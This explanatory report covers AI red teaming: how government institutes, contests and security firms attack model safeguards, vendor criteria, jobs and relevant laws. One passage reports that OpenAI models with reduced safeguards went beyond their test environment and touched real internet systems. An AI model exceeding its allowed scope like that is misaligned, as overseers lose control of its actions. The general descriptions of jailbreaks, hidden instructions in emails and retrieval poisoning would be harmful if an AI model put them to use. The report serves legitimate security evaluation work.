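OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what such testers do. From May 2025, the British institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that look for it. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

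The two sides met about once a week for several months. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again. They wrote more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to retrain some filters and close gaps that could let harmful material through unchecked. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

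This access made the tests efficient but less realistic, because criminals can't read the monitors' reasoning or attack for weeks without risking a ban. A flaw the institute found might therefore have been very hard for anyone else to find. But a failed attack by testers with this access is much better evidence of safety than one by someone who can only use the chat interface.

Early access also helped CAISI break into ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, because its staff could study how the system worked before they attacked the released version. At first they thought the conventional flaws they had found were useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they saw how to combine the flaws with hidden instructions, which a tester with only a week and a checklist might have missed.

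A publicly funded institute still needs permission to see unreleased models, so it is not fully independent. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to temporarily withhold their unreleased models from the British institute. It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute, as Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The White House soon dropped the request, according to a newspaper report that The Straits Times summarised on 12 October in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

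The American institute faces doubts about its own independence. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had received a request to report informally to a White House office. (The report uses a new name for the institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

The public also knows little about the rules for American tests. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement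 between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell what a model must withstand to satisfy the government.

### The Gray Swan Arena

Public contests let outsiders attack AI systems without an invitation. DEF CON 31 held one over a weekend in 2023. In September 2024, Gray Swan opened the Arena, a permanent website where people compete for prize money by getting models to break their rules.

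Most AI products were still chatbots then, and they were bad at following their rules. Gray Swan's Matt Fredrikson told Kahn that open models from Chinese developers could often be broken within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day. The most successful contestant on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a company probably would not have found by advertising for a security engineer.

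Contestants have another advantage over the staff described in *Organization Matters*, because they win money by breaking the model and no manager can ask them to go easy on the defenders. But on the public site they can attack only models with guardrails. Gray Swan also runs private contests for the leading developers, sometimes using models without guardrails. It vets participants in these contests and requires them to sign nondisclosure agreements, so they have less freedom than public contestants.

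The Arena's community grew to about 15,000 people. Fredrikson says it has not shrunk, but would have if Gray Swan had not worked hard to keep people interested. He also says that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the most advanced models, because attacks on agents require more technical skill.

The figure of 15,000 is a poor estimate of how many people can do this, because Gray Swan bases it on participation in its online chat channel. Gray Swan's month-long contest in 2025 drew almost 2,000 people, and a later contest drew 464. That drop is consistent with Fredrikson's account, but the later contest probably appealed to fewer people from the start because it allowed only indirect attacks.

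On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far, again about indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November. The new site also has beginner exercises that stay open between contests, and the best performers can be invited to work on tests for clients. If Fredrikson is right that the supply of able testers is shrinking, a contest company can no longer rely only on talented amateurs turning up and has to train some testers itself.

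### The case for and against secrecy

Except in public contests, outsiders mostly depend on the developer, which chooses them, usually pays them and can often stop them from publishing. This makes it reasonable to ask how much their approval of a model is worth. OpenAI partly answered this in November 2025 by publishing extracts from its contracts with outside assessors.

The company offers to pay all of these assessors, in money or in free use of its models, although some refuse. It says that payment never depends on the results. That removes the most direct incentive to flatter the company, but testers may still hope to be invited back, and a developer can favour agreeable testers by choosing them again.

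The terms on publication are a bigger problem. Testers sign nondisclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. OpenAI says it checks their reports for confidential information and factual accuracy. But under the extracts, anything a tester creates or discovers with an unreleased model is confidential, and earlier versions of a released model count as unreleased. If a tester found a dangerous ability in a March version and OpenAI released a retrained version in May, the tester would still need permission to describe the March version. One extract ends the confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then OpenAI may well have replaced the model.

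In practice, OpenAI has let testers publish their findings after its review. Apollo Research, the security company Irregular and METR, which measures what AI agents can do, have all released reports on its models this way. Readers can't tell from these reports whether OpenAI has blocked others or had findings removed.

Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. If a tester published a new jailbreak before the developer had fixed it, criminals could use it too. Testers also see unreleased products and may work with competitors. Deep access can itself be dangerous, as two outside evaluations showed in the summer of 2026. The testers, including the British institute, were measuring how well OpenAI models with reduced safeguards could hack. According to OpenAI (2026), some of the models went beyond the test environment and interacted with real systems on the internet. The company said it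 would review how it handles requests for internet access and for reduced safeguards.

These are strong reasons to vet testers, keep working attacks secret and delay a report until the developer has had time to fix the problems. They are much weaker reasons to require approval of a tester's conclusions. An attacker gains very little from reading that an expert broke a model's safeguards in six hours, but that information is important to a hospital considering buying the model.

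Elsewhere, developers have accepted less secrecy, such as the six-month delay at DEF CON 31 and Anthropic's agreed publication dates for reports of cyber jailbreaks. OpenAI now recommends that outside evaluators disclose which version they tested, how much effort they spent and how they checked for errors. To judge a tester's independence, readers also need to know who paid for the work and whether the developer had anything removed from the report.

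## Security firms that sell AI testing, and the charge of relabelling

Most companies that use AI do not develop their own models, and no government institute will test their chatbots, so companies that want a test usually hire a security firm. Many of these firms sold penetration tests for years before they offered any service with "AI" in its name, so a buyer has good reason to ask whether anything besides the name has changed. Relabelling means selling an existing security service under an AI name without a matching change in what the firm tests or how it tests.

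### Three services with similar names

If the poster shop asked for an "AI penetration test", it could receive offers for three different services:

- In a test of an AI system, the tester attacks the shop's chatbot or email assistant, for example by hiding an instruction in a complaint.
- In an ordinary test of a company that uses AI, the tester attacks the shop's network, website and staff accounts. The tester might find the password for the assistant's settings in a shared folder, but would not try to mislead the assistant.
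- In AI-enabled penetration testing, the tester uses AI to attack ordinary systems, such as the order page. The shop need not own any AI at all.

Each of these can be worth buying, but they serve different purposes. If the owner fears that a stranger's email could make the assistant issue refunds, an AI-enabled test of the order page will not help.

Security firms sell different AI services under similar names, so a client can easily buy the wrong one. IBM's hacking team offers both "Security for AI" and "AI for security" on its web page *X-Force Red offensive security services*. In the first, the team tests clients' AI systems for problems such as prompt injection; in the second, it uses AI, overseen by experts, to test clients' other systems faster. The security company CrowdStrike sells an AI Systems Security Assessment that is closer to an ordinary security review. Its staff look for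 AI tools in use across a company, including ones that employees adopted without permission, and check who can access them and how they are set up.

### CREST's two accreditations

CREST, a non-profit industry body that accredits security firms, now treats two of these services separately. On 28 July 2026 it opened an accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, explains that it adds two sets of requirements to the existing standards, one for how a firm governs its use of AI in general and one for how its testers use AI during a penetration test. More than 50 members had already started the process.

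The accreditation is optional. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, said it differs from a voluntary pledge because CREST can use its complaints and discipline process against a firm that breaks the rules (Poireault, 2026, *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). That article's opening sentence calls the accredited services "AI penetration testing", which a hurried buyer could take to mean tests of AI. By 3 September, ten firms had the accreditation (Poireault, 2026, *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*).

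In late August CREST opened a different accreditation, Security Testing of AI, for firms that test AI systems. Tarre (2026) reports in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* that assessors look at a firm's technical skills, methods, tools, quality controls and the evidence behind its conclusions. The tests must cover the whole system, including the prompts, data sources, memory, tools and surrounding software. Applicants must also hold CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time.

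A firm with only the July accreditation has shown that it uses AI responsibly in its own work, but not that it can test a chatbot. A buyer therefore needs to check the accreditation's full name, not just look for "CREST" and "AI".

### What CREST's surveys found

Two surveys by CREST show how common AI has become in ordinary penetration testing. In research published in March 2026, CREST found that 69% of penetration testing providers used AI and that 76% had increased their use over the past year. The second figure may be higher because it includes firms that were still experimenting, whereas Poireault describes the 69% as firms that use AI in daily service delivery. According to CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*, 47% of organisations used AI to write reports and 44% used it for vulnerability scanning.

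The second survey, from November, covered 26 providers of threat-led penetration testing. Despite its name, this is close to a red team exercise, because the testers use intelligence about real attackers to imitate those most likely to target the client. The survey focused on financial services, where regulators require some organisations to have such tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, reports that 21 of the providers (81%) used AI beyond experiments. They used it most often for reporting and assessment, followed by reconnaissance and preparation. About two-thirds expected it to support at least 40% of their tasks within a year.

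None of the 11 regulated providers that answered the question allowed AI to test autonomously, and only one commercial provider did. The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 reports in *資安滲透測試大舉導入AI 最新調查* (2026) that the 26 firms came from 10 countries. Its headline says that all of them strictly forbid full automation, which leaves out the one exception. Even if the 11 regulated firms were a random sample, it would be too small to rule out that as many as 24% of all such firms allow autonomous testing.

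The firms had practical reasons for caution. An AI that attacks a bank's live systems might go beyond the agreed scope, and 68% of respondents ranked control of the test among their top three risks. But requiring a person's approval can distort the result. If the AI finds a working password at two in the morning and has to wait until nine for permission to use it, the bank's defenders have seven more hours to notice the intruder than a real attacker would give them. CREST recommends recording such changes and considering how they affect the conclusions.

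The firms were equally worried about confidentiality. When asked which uses of AI most clearly require the client's explicit approval, 92% chose sending client information to an outside AI service and 62% chose autonomous testing. A penetration tester may see a client's passwords, customer records and unfixed flaws, and could pass all of them to another company through a careless prompt.

Among providers that used AI to imitate attackers, 86% said it made the imitation more accurate and realistic. This figure reflects the opinion of people who sell the service, not a comparison of matched tests with and without AI. CREST also warns that a model may suggest similar generic tactics for every attacker, which would defeat the purpose of imitating a particular one.

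### How three firms describe their services

Comparing a firm's service descriptions from before and after it adopted an AI name can show what it says it changed. According to IBM's original announcement, the company launched X-Force Red in 2016 to test applications, networks, hardware and people. An IBM page from about early 2024, *X-Force Red Offensive Security Services*, described a team of more than 200 hackers who also tested cash machines, cars and cloud services, but it did not list AI testing. In May 2024 IBM published a brief offering tests of AI.

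CrowdStrike launched AI Red Team Services in November 2024. It was already selling penetration tests, simulated attacks modelled on real attackers, and exercises in which a red team attacks while a blue team defends (CrowdStrike, 2020). Outpost24 has launched a service called AI Pentesting, which IoT Insider describes as an extension of the company's established penetration testing practice.

| Service | Targets | Methods | Staff | What the client gets |
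|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, about early 2024 | Applications, networks, hardware and people | Penetration tests and imitation of attackers | More than 200 hackers | Help with finding, ranking and fixing flaws |
| IBM's AI testing, May 2024 | AI applications, platforms, training systems and models | Ordinary security tests, plus prompt injection, data poisoning and attempts to copy a model | Data scientists, AI red teamers and application testers | Findings with an estimate of the possible financial loss |
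| CrowdStrike before the AI service | Systems, networks and applications | Penetration tests, imitation of attackers, and red team against blue team | Red team and security consultants | An account of the attack, recommendations and a meeting |
| CrowdStrike's AI Red Team Services | AI applications, plugins and data sources | The same three kinds of exercise, with tests for OWASP's top ten risks of language models | The company's security experts | A report and advice on securing AI |
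| Outpost24's AI Pentesting | Models, prompts, agents, data retrieval and connecting software | Mapping the system, attacking it and checking what it can access | Specialists from its testing practice | Findings ranked by severity, with AI-specific repairs |

IBM describes the largest change. It added data scientists to its team, and its model tests include checking whether someone can manipulate a model into producing harmful content, which its earlier services did not cover. It also had some older expertise, since its research division released a toolkit in 2018 for attacking and defending machine learning models.

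Even so, IBM openly builds two of the service's four parts on its existing work. For AI applications, it combines ordinary application testing with attacks specific to AI, focusing on the application rather than "the underlying model itself". For the systems clients use to train models, it uses traditional red teaming. The testers might start from the office network and see whether they can reach the training data, or check what an intruder could do with a developer's computer. A client that buys only this second part gets something close to an ordinary security test of a company that uses AI.

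CrowdStrike's descriptions changed less. Its data sheet for AI Red Team Services lists an "AI Application Penetration Test", an "Adversarial Emulation Exercise" and a "Red Team / Blue Team Exercise", which correspond closely to three services on its 2020 list. The penetration test has some new content, because OWASP's top ten for language models includes prompt injection and other problems that an ordinary web test would not look for. CrowdStrike also says it tailors its simulated attacks to the client's AI systems.

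The red team and blue team exercise is harder to distinguish from the old one. In the data sheet, the AI in this exercise is CrowdStrike's own assistant, Charlotte AI, which helps the defenders investigate, and there is no mention of the red team attacking an AI system. Going by the wording alone, a client could buy this part of an AI red teaming service and get an ordinary exercise in which the defenders use AI.

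In its launch announcement, CrowdStrike (2024) said that the service focuses exclusively on AI systems and that, unlike traditional security testing, it imitates the tactics of known attackers. But CrowdStrike had already offered, in a 2020 brochure, a consultant who would mimic current attackers' techniques, and it offers the same on the web page for its ordinary *Adversary Emulation Exercise*.

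Outpost24 says it adapts the human checks from its established practice to the behaviour of AI systems. Its testers examine how a model responds to hostile text and how it uses tools and sensitive data, so the targets are new. The firm also advertises more than five years of CREST-certified expertise, which must be in ordinary penetration testing because CREST had no accreditation for testing AI before August 2026. For AI testing, the firm follows a method from the training company OffSec.

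### The charge and the defence

The charge of relabelling is serious because buyers often cannot tell whether they got what they paid for, so a firm can bill for specialist work without hiring specialists. If the firm tests the web server, the login page and the database and finds real flaws, the client gets a competent report and may assume the firm also tested the chatbot thoroughly. The client may then give the chatbot access to customer records, and be worse off than if it had known that nobody had tested the chatbot.

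People who sell these tests admit the danger. Chris Thompson, who led X-Force Red, argued at the launch of IBM's service that security teams cannot test AI in the same way as other software. Thompson warned in *Evolving red teaming for AI environments* that teams without knowledge of data science run a high risk of falsely reporting that an AI system is safe. CREST's Benson said that offering AI security testing is different from being able to do it well. IoT Insider wrote in its report on the August accreditation that buyers had few ways to tell specialists from firms "simply claiming expertise".

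Some of the wording is also suspect. IBM's brief promotes the AI service by claiming that good penetration tests help save $1.49 million per data breach. That figure comes from a report IBM published in 2023, before it sold the service, so it does not measure the value of testing AI. Both the brief and Thompson's article also offer tests for "membership interference". The brief describes this as finding out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, which matches an attack that researchers call membership inference. The mistake does not show that the testers are incompetent, but a buyer could reasonably ask to speak to one before signing.

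The main defence against the charge of relabelling is that an AI product consists mostly of ordinary software. Microsoft's AI red team found a serious flaw in an outdated video converter, not in a model. The OWASP AI Exchange lists conventional penetration testing as one of three strategies for testing an AI system's security, alongside checks of the model's performance and attacks on the model. CREST takes the same view in requiring AI testers to have its ordinary accreditation. A firm that uses a twenty-year-old method to find an exposed database behind a chatbot has still protected the chatbot's users.

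The German security firm usd goes further and objects to a narrow focus on AI red teaming. Its review of a guide for buyers, *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), argues that a tester should examine the whole system, including permissions and data flows. It adds that people in German-speaking markets would usually call the services in the guide penetration tests, not red teaming. On that view, a penetration testing firm that offers to test a chatbot is doing its usual work on a new kind of product.

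This is a good reason to include ordinary tests in an AI assessment, but not to sell them alone as one. If the tester could have written the same report with the client's model switched off, the client bought an ordinary test. By this standard, Outpost24's description and most of IBM's and CrowdStrike's go beyond relabelling. CrowdStrike's red team and blue team exercise may be an exception, since its description does not mention an AI target.

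A firm can also make the opposite mistake, running a stock set of jailbreaks against the chatbot and never examining the server. This isn't relabelling as defined here, because the activity is new, but it may mislead the client just as badly.

All these comparisons are based on how firms describe their testing, not on the testing itself. A marketing department may describe an excellent test vaguely, or may describe a test that the firm's staff cannot perform. Firms also rename services for reasons unrelated to testing. CrowdStrike has a page headed *AI Security Testing Services* whose text still refers to "AI Red Team Services".

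Nobody appears to have measured how common relabelling is. CREST surveyed firms about their use of AI, but not about whether their AI tests differed from their older ones. Measuring it would require contracts, test plans and reports from a representative sample of firms, from before and after they began calling their work AI red teaming. Clients keep those documents confidential because they describe weaknesses in their systems. The charge is plausible, and firms have a clear incentive to relabel, but an estimate such as "most AI red teaming is relabelled" would be a guess.

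### OWASP's criteria, applied to a proposal

Buyers have to choose a provider before such a study exists. In February 2026 OWASP published the guide that usd reviewed, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, to help them recognise superficial offers, including those that consist only of jailbreaks. It covers both consultancies and automated tools, and distinguishes simple systems, such as a chatbot that answers questions from company documents, from advanced ones, such as agents that use tools.

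Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* lists signs of a good vendor, including reproducible tests over several turns, attacks designed for the client's system, and a person who verifies every serious finding. Its warning signs include a stock collection of jailbreaks presented as original work, a promise of complete coverage, and tests that cover only a model's text output when the system can also take actions.

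Suppose the poster shop wants to test its staff assistant, the agent that reads email and can issue refunds, and a firm offers a "Complete AI Red Team Assessment" for $15,000. The table compares the proposal with OWASP's criteria.

| What the firm proposes | Problem under the criteria | What the shop should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 jailbreaks from its "proprietary library" | The prompts may be a stock collection | Attacks written for this assistant, with examples |
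| "Complete coverage with one click" | No test can cover everything | A list of what the test leaves out |
| Typing prompts and grading the replies | It ignores the assistant's actions | Malicious emails, and a check of the refund records |
| A new conversation for every prompt | It misses attacks that use stored notes | Tests that continue from one session to the next |
| A security score out of 100 | Nobody can tell how the firm calculates it | The number of tries, the successes and the rule for counting them |
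| An automatic report | A judge's mistakes may go straight into the findings | A person who checks and repeats each serious finding |
| "Secure cloud processing" | It does not explain who receives the data | Names of outside AI providers, access rules and a deletion date |

The score is precise but can leave out what the shop needs to know. If the assistant refused 2,610 of the 3,000 prompts, it would score 87, but the other 390 replies might be mildly rude jokes or might contain customers' addresses. Even with a score of 100, the shop would know nothing about refunds, because the firm never sent the assistant an email or checked whether money moved.

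A better proposal might offer to send 20 malicious emails, 25 times each, to a copy of the assistant with fake accounts. If 10 of the 500 tries produced a refund and all 10 came from the same email, the overall success rate would be 2%, but that email would have worked 40% of the time. The developer would know which email to investigate first, and the owner could estimate how much money was at risk.

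In its guide, OWASP also asks for logs detailed enough to replay a multi-step attack. A developer can use the replay to see where things went wrong, for instance whether the assistant misread the email or the refund software failed to check a limit, but it cannot show how often the attack would work again.

According to the guide, serious vendors should support automatic retests after a fix and offer a safe environment for destructive actions. The guide also describes tools that run on the client's own computers as important for sensitive data.

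The firm usd finds the guide useful but thinks its division into simple and advanced systems is too coarse, because a chatbot that looks simple may still handle sensitive data or trigger actions in other software. This criticism is sound, and the shop should start from what its assistant can reach and do rather than from whether it is labelled simple or advanced. The firm also thinks OWASP pays too much attention to automated tools, which it says cannot yet match the creativity of experienced testers. But usd has an interest in saying so because it sells expert testing, and automated attackers have done better than it suggests in narrow tasks such as prompt injection.

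Like any list of criteria, the guide has the weakness that sellers can read it too. A firm can easily add "multi-turn testing" and "human verification" to its next proposal. A report from an earlier job, with the client's details removed, is better evidence. The shop could check whether the report gives enough detail to repeat each attack and includes a finding that a standard set of prompts would probably have missed. The shop could also ask which of the named staff will do the work.

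### Larger companies buy the specialists

Some established firms have added AI testing by buying a specialist. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, announced in April 2025 that it would buy Protect AI, which sold tools for scanning and attacking AI models. In November 2025 the cloud security company Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX, whose software attacks AI applications automatically. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, the maker of the open-source testing tool. None of the three buyers gave a price in its announcement.

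A purchase of this kind differs from relabelling because the buyer gets people and software it did not have before. But it also puts testing and protection under one owner, which then has a reason to look hardest for problems its own products can solve. The same incentive can arise without a purchase, as when CrowdStrike announced that it would combine its AI tests with Falcon products that protect data and monitor AI systems. A client can reduce the problem by asking for fixes that do not depend on the tester's products, such as removing a permission that an AI assistant doesn't need.

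OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo creates a more direct conflict of interest, because OpenAI sells models that Promptfoo's users test. The owner of a testing tool can influence the results by deciding which attacks to include and how soon to add one that works well on its own models. It also chooses the default settings, which many users never change. If the tool uses an OpenAI model as the judge, the scores may favour one developer's style of answer, even if nobody intended that.

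A slight bias towards one developer would matter little to the poster shop if it runs Promptfoo after every change to its chatbot, because it is mainly comparing the chatbot with an earlier version. The bias would matter much more to a hospital that uses the tool to choose between an OpenAI model and a competitor's. The hospital should keep all the answers and have people or another company's model judge a sample of them.

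Open source code offers some protection, because anyone can read the attacks and the grading instructions, add to them, or continue with a separate copy if OpenAI takes the tool in an unwelcome direction. But this works only if somebody checks the code, and it does not extend to parts that run on the company's own servers. Users who send results there should find out who can read them, because a list of successful attacks on a competitor's model would be valuable to OpenAI.

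Like Promptfoo, PyRIT and garak belong to companies that also develop models, Microsoft and NVIDIA respectively. Developers have good reason to want tools that find faults in their own models before attackers do, and this ownership does not make the tools unreliable. But even with a well-known free tool, a buyer who needs an independent assessment must have someone with no stake in the result choose the attacks, check the judge and decide what goes into the report.

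## Jobs, training and working conditions since 2023

The outside experts who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI each did a week's work or less. By September 2026, employers were advertising full-time jobs for AI red team engineers. Demand has grown, but there appears to be no census of the people who do this work, and most of the available figures cover a broader category.

### What the job figures show

The most specific evidence comes from the SANS Institute (2026), a security training company. In September 2026 it screened 10,643 job postings on employers' hiring sites and identified ten AI security roles. Employers use four of these as job titles, including AI Red Team Engineer. Five are existing security jobs with added AI duties, and no employer has yet given the tenth a title.

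SANS does not say how many of the postings were for red team engineers. Geller (2026) reports in *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* that the SANS tracker shows businesses seeking "hundreds" of AI security specialists. That figure covers every role, so the tracker shows at most hundreds of openings for AI red team engineers. The tracker may miss unadvertised jobs and jobs listed outside security. SANS recommends its own courses for each role, so it benefits if the field looks promising.

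Figures that show faster growth tend to cover more than red teaming. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports LinkedIn's statement that AI safety vacancies rose 91% in twelve months. These include jobs for policy analysts and engineers who never attack a model, and the article gives no starting number. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* reports a finding by the Cisco-founded AI Workforce Consortium that 28.5% of cybersecurity postings in the G7 countries required AI skills from October 2025 to March 2026, up from 14.2% a year earlier. However, employers may want those skills for writing reports or sorting alarms rather than testing AI.

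The recruitment company CyberSN found no such increase in the United States. According to its *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), 14.6% of cybersecurity postings in the first nine months of 2026 mentioned AI, slightly less than a year before. The two studies cover different countries, months and job sites, but their results differ enough that relying on either percentage alone would be risky.

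CyberSN's figures are more useful for the jobs closest to red teaming. They group penetration testers, red teamers and application security engineers under "offense", which made up 4.6% of postings in both 2023 and 2026. Because total postings fell, offense postings dropped from roughly 12,600 in the first nine months of 2023 to 10,900 in the same months of 2026. Advertised offensive security jobs as a whole have therefore not grown alongside AI red teaming.

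About 23% of the offensive postings in 2026, or roughly 2,500, mentioned AI, up from 18.5% a year earlier. But the number of jobs may not have increased. If offensive postings fell by 26.4% over that year, as cybersecurity postings did overall, the number mentioning AI would have dropped by about 7%. Some of these employers wanted testers who use AI rather than attack it.

Bounty payments are another partial measure. HackerOne runs programmes in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. SecurityBrief US reports that HackerOne paid out more than $2.1 million for AI-related flaws, an increase of 339%, which implies about $480,000 the year before. Its payouts for all flaws totalled $81 million in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025), so AI accounted for about 2.6%, enough to pay 14 people $150,000 each.

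It is unclear whether that growth continued. HackerOne's 2025 edition reported a 210% rise in AI vulnerability reports in one year, while HackerOne (2026) reports a 222% rise in valid reports over two years. If both figures count the same thing and the first covers the first of those two years, reports grew only about 4% in the second. But the earlier figure may include invalid reports, so the two may not be comparable.

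There seem to be no reliable public totals for team sizes or course enrolments either. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) says that almost every company working on generative AI has some kind of red team workforce, but doesn't estimate how many people that involves. Together, the figures suggest that AI red teaming has become a recognised job, that few openings use that name, and that much of the new work has gone to people who already had security jobs.

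### Who does the work, and how they get in

The job title covers people with very different skills. The table describes five common arrangements.

| Kind of work | What the person does | What they need to know | Usual way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried tester | Tests an employer's models or products, often throughout development | Programming, security and how models behave | Security, software or machine learning |
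| Consultant | Tests clients' systems and explains the findings | Much the same, plus how to agree a scope and write a report | A job at a penetration testing firm |
| Subject expert | Judges answers about chemistry, law, medicine or a particular culture for a few hours or days | The subject, and often no programming | An invitation from a developer |
| Contest player | Attacks models for prizes or bounties | Persuasive writing and, for agents, more technical skill | Signing up on a public site |
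| Contract worker | Writes harmful prompts and labels the replies in bulk | The language and the labelling rules | A crowdwork platform or data company |

People can move between these arrangements, as Gray Swan's best contest players do when they join tests for clients. A penetration tester who moves into AI can already plan an attack and write a report, so they mostly need to learn how models behave.

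Some employers look for quite different people. July AI advertised for writers, storytellers and creative thinkers (July AI's *AI Red Teamer*). Such a background suits testing a model through conversation, where inventing a believable character may matter more than knowing how a network works. It would be poor preparation for a job at the security company Horizon3.ai, which wanted exceptional programming skills and deep experience of offensive security, and offered $238,000 to $280,000 a year (*Principal Attack Engineer, AI/LLM*, 2026).

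Other advertised salaries vary even more. In spring 2026 the job board page *AI Red Teaming & Offensive Security* listed an AI red teamer post at 10a Labs for $70,000 to $90,000, and a research engineer post on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team for $320,000 to $850,000. The Anthropic post is a research job at one of the best-funded AI developers, so it is a poor guide to ordinary testers' pay. According to ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles*, SANS puts pay for AI red team specialists at up to $220,000. These are advertised ranges or upper limits, not average earnings.

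Hourly pay differs just as widely. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruiting firm's guide, lists rates from $15 an hour for entry-level data labelers to more than $500 for some subject experts. The guide covers everyone who helps train models, so red teaming rates may differ. An expert paid $500 an hour may still earn little from the work in a year, because a developer might need only two days of their time. Gillespie and colleagues write that some companies reward experts with free use of their models, job opportunities or prestige instead of money.

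Salaried jobs are the hardest for beginners to get. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports that senior-titled cybersecurity roles grew 65% while junior ones grew 5.9%. In a Cisco survey cited in the article, 49% of employers said junior candidates lacked hands-on experience with AI agents, and 48% said these candidates lacked technical depth in security. These figures cover all of cybersecurity, but beginners probably face the same problem in AI red teaming, since SANS describes most AI security jobs as work added to a job someone already holds. Someone without such a job can at least practise on public contest sites and cite the results.

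### What a certificate tests

Training companies have started to sell qualifications for people making this move. OffSec, known for its practical hacking exams, launched its AI-300 course on 31 March 2026. The course costs at least $1,749 and contains 50 to 100 hours of material, according to OffSec's *AI-300*. It is aimed at experienced penetration testers, red teamers and security engineers, and OffSec expects students to already know the basics of both security and language models.

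The syllabus from OffSec (2026) has 11 modules. Students learn to find a company's AI systems, attack single agents, and impersonate one agent to deceive another. They plant false material in the document collections that a model searches before answering. They also recover private information from embeddings, the lists of numbers that AI systems use to represent the meaning of text. Other modules cover the software that connects models to tools, tampering with models or training data before a company uses them, and the cloud servers that run AI. The last module is a practice attack on a whole company.

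In the exam, candidates have 24 hours to break into a simulated company network of ten machines. Two have no flaws and are there for realism. Six form two chains of three, each starting at a publicly accessible machine and leading to the domain controller, the server that manages accounts on the network. The tenth is a standalone machine inside the network with a flaw involving AI.

OffSec gives the points for each type of target and a total of 100. Only one combination of machines produces that total:

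| Target | Number | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI machines in the two chains | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Separate AI machine | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Conventional machines | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Domain controller | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The pass mark is 75. The five AI machines are worth 75 points and the rest of the exam is worth 25, so a penetration tester who ignored the AI machines would fail. Candidates would probably also have to break into conventional machines to reach the AI machines behind them, so the exam tests both sets of skills, with much more weight on AI.

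Candidates then have another 24 hours to submit a report detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat every attack. They can lose all the points for a target if the report is inadequate. They may use any tool, and OffSec warns that the exam will probably be extremely hard without AI.

The qualification is good evidence that someone can attack a company's AI systems under time pressure, but much weaker evidence that they can probe for harms. The module descriptions do not mention bias, false medical advice, users in distress or measuring how often an attack works. Other new qualifications also concentrate on security. GIAC, the certification body linked to SANS, says all its new AI certificates use live labs and hands-on tests.

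Employers also lack an agreed standard for excellent work. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields to rank ways of improving AI security. A specification for top-tier AI red teaming came second for cost-effectiveness, though it was not among the ten the experts considered most important. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and could benefit from such a standard. They disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias.

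### Laws that create work for testers

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest legal duty. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, an amount only large developers can afford. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

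The Act allows developers to use their own staff, so it creates demand for testing but not necessarily for outside testers. The duty to test falls on the model's developer, not on every company that uses the model. The poster shop would not have to hire a red team under Article 55 just because its chatbot runs on a powerful model. Companies that sell testing can blur the difference between developers and users. IoT Insider's report on Outpost24's AI testing service cites the Act as a source of growing regulatory pressure without explaining which companies must do adversarial testing.

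American state laws are less direct. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to explain how they use outside assessors, but they do not have to hire any. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A developer will probably need tests to write a credible framework, but publishing one is not the same as having a red team attack the model.

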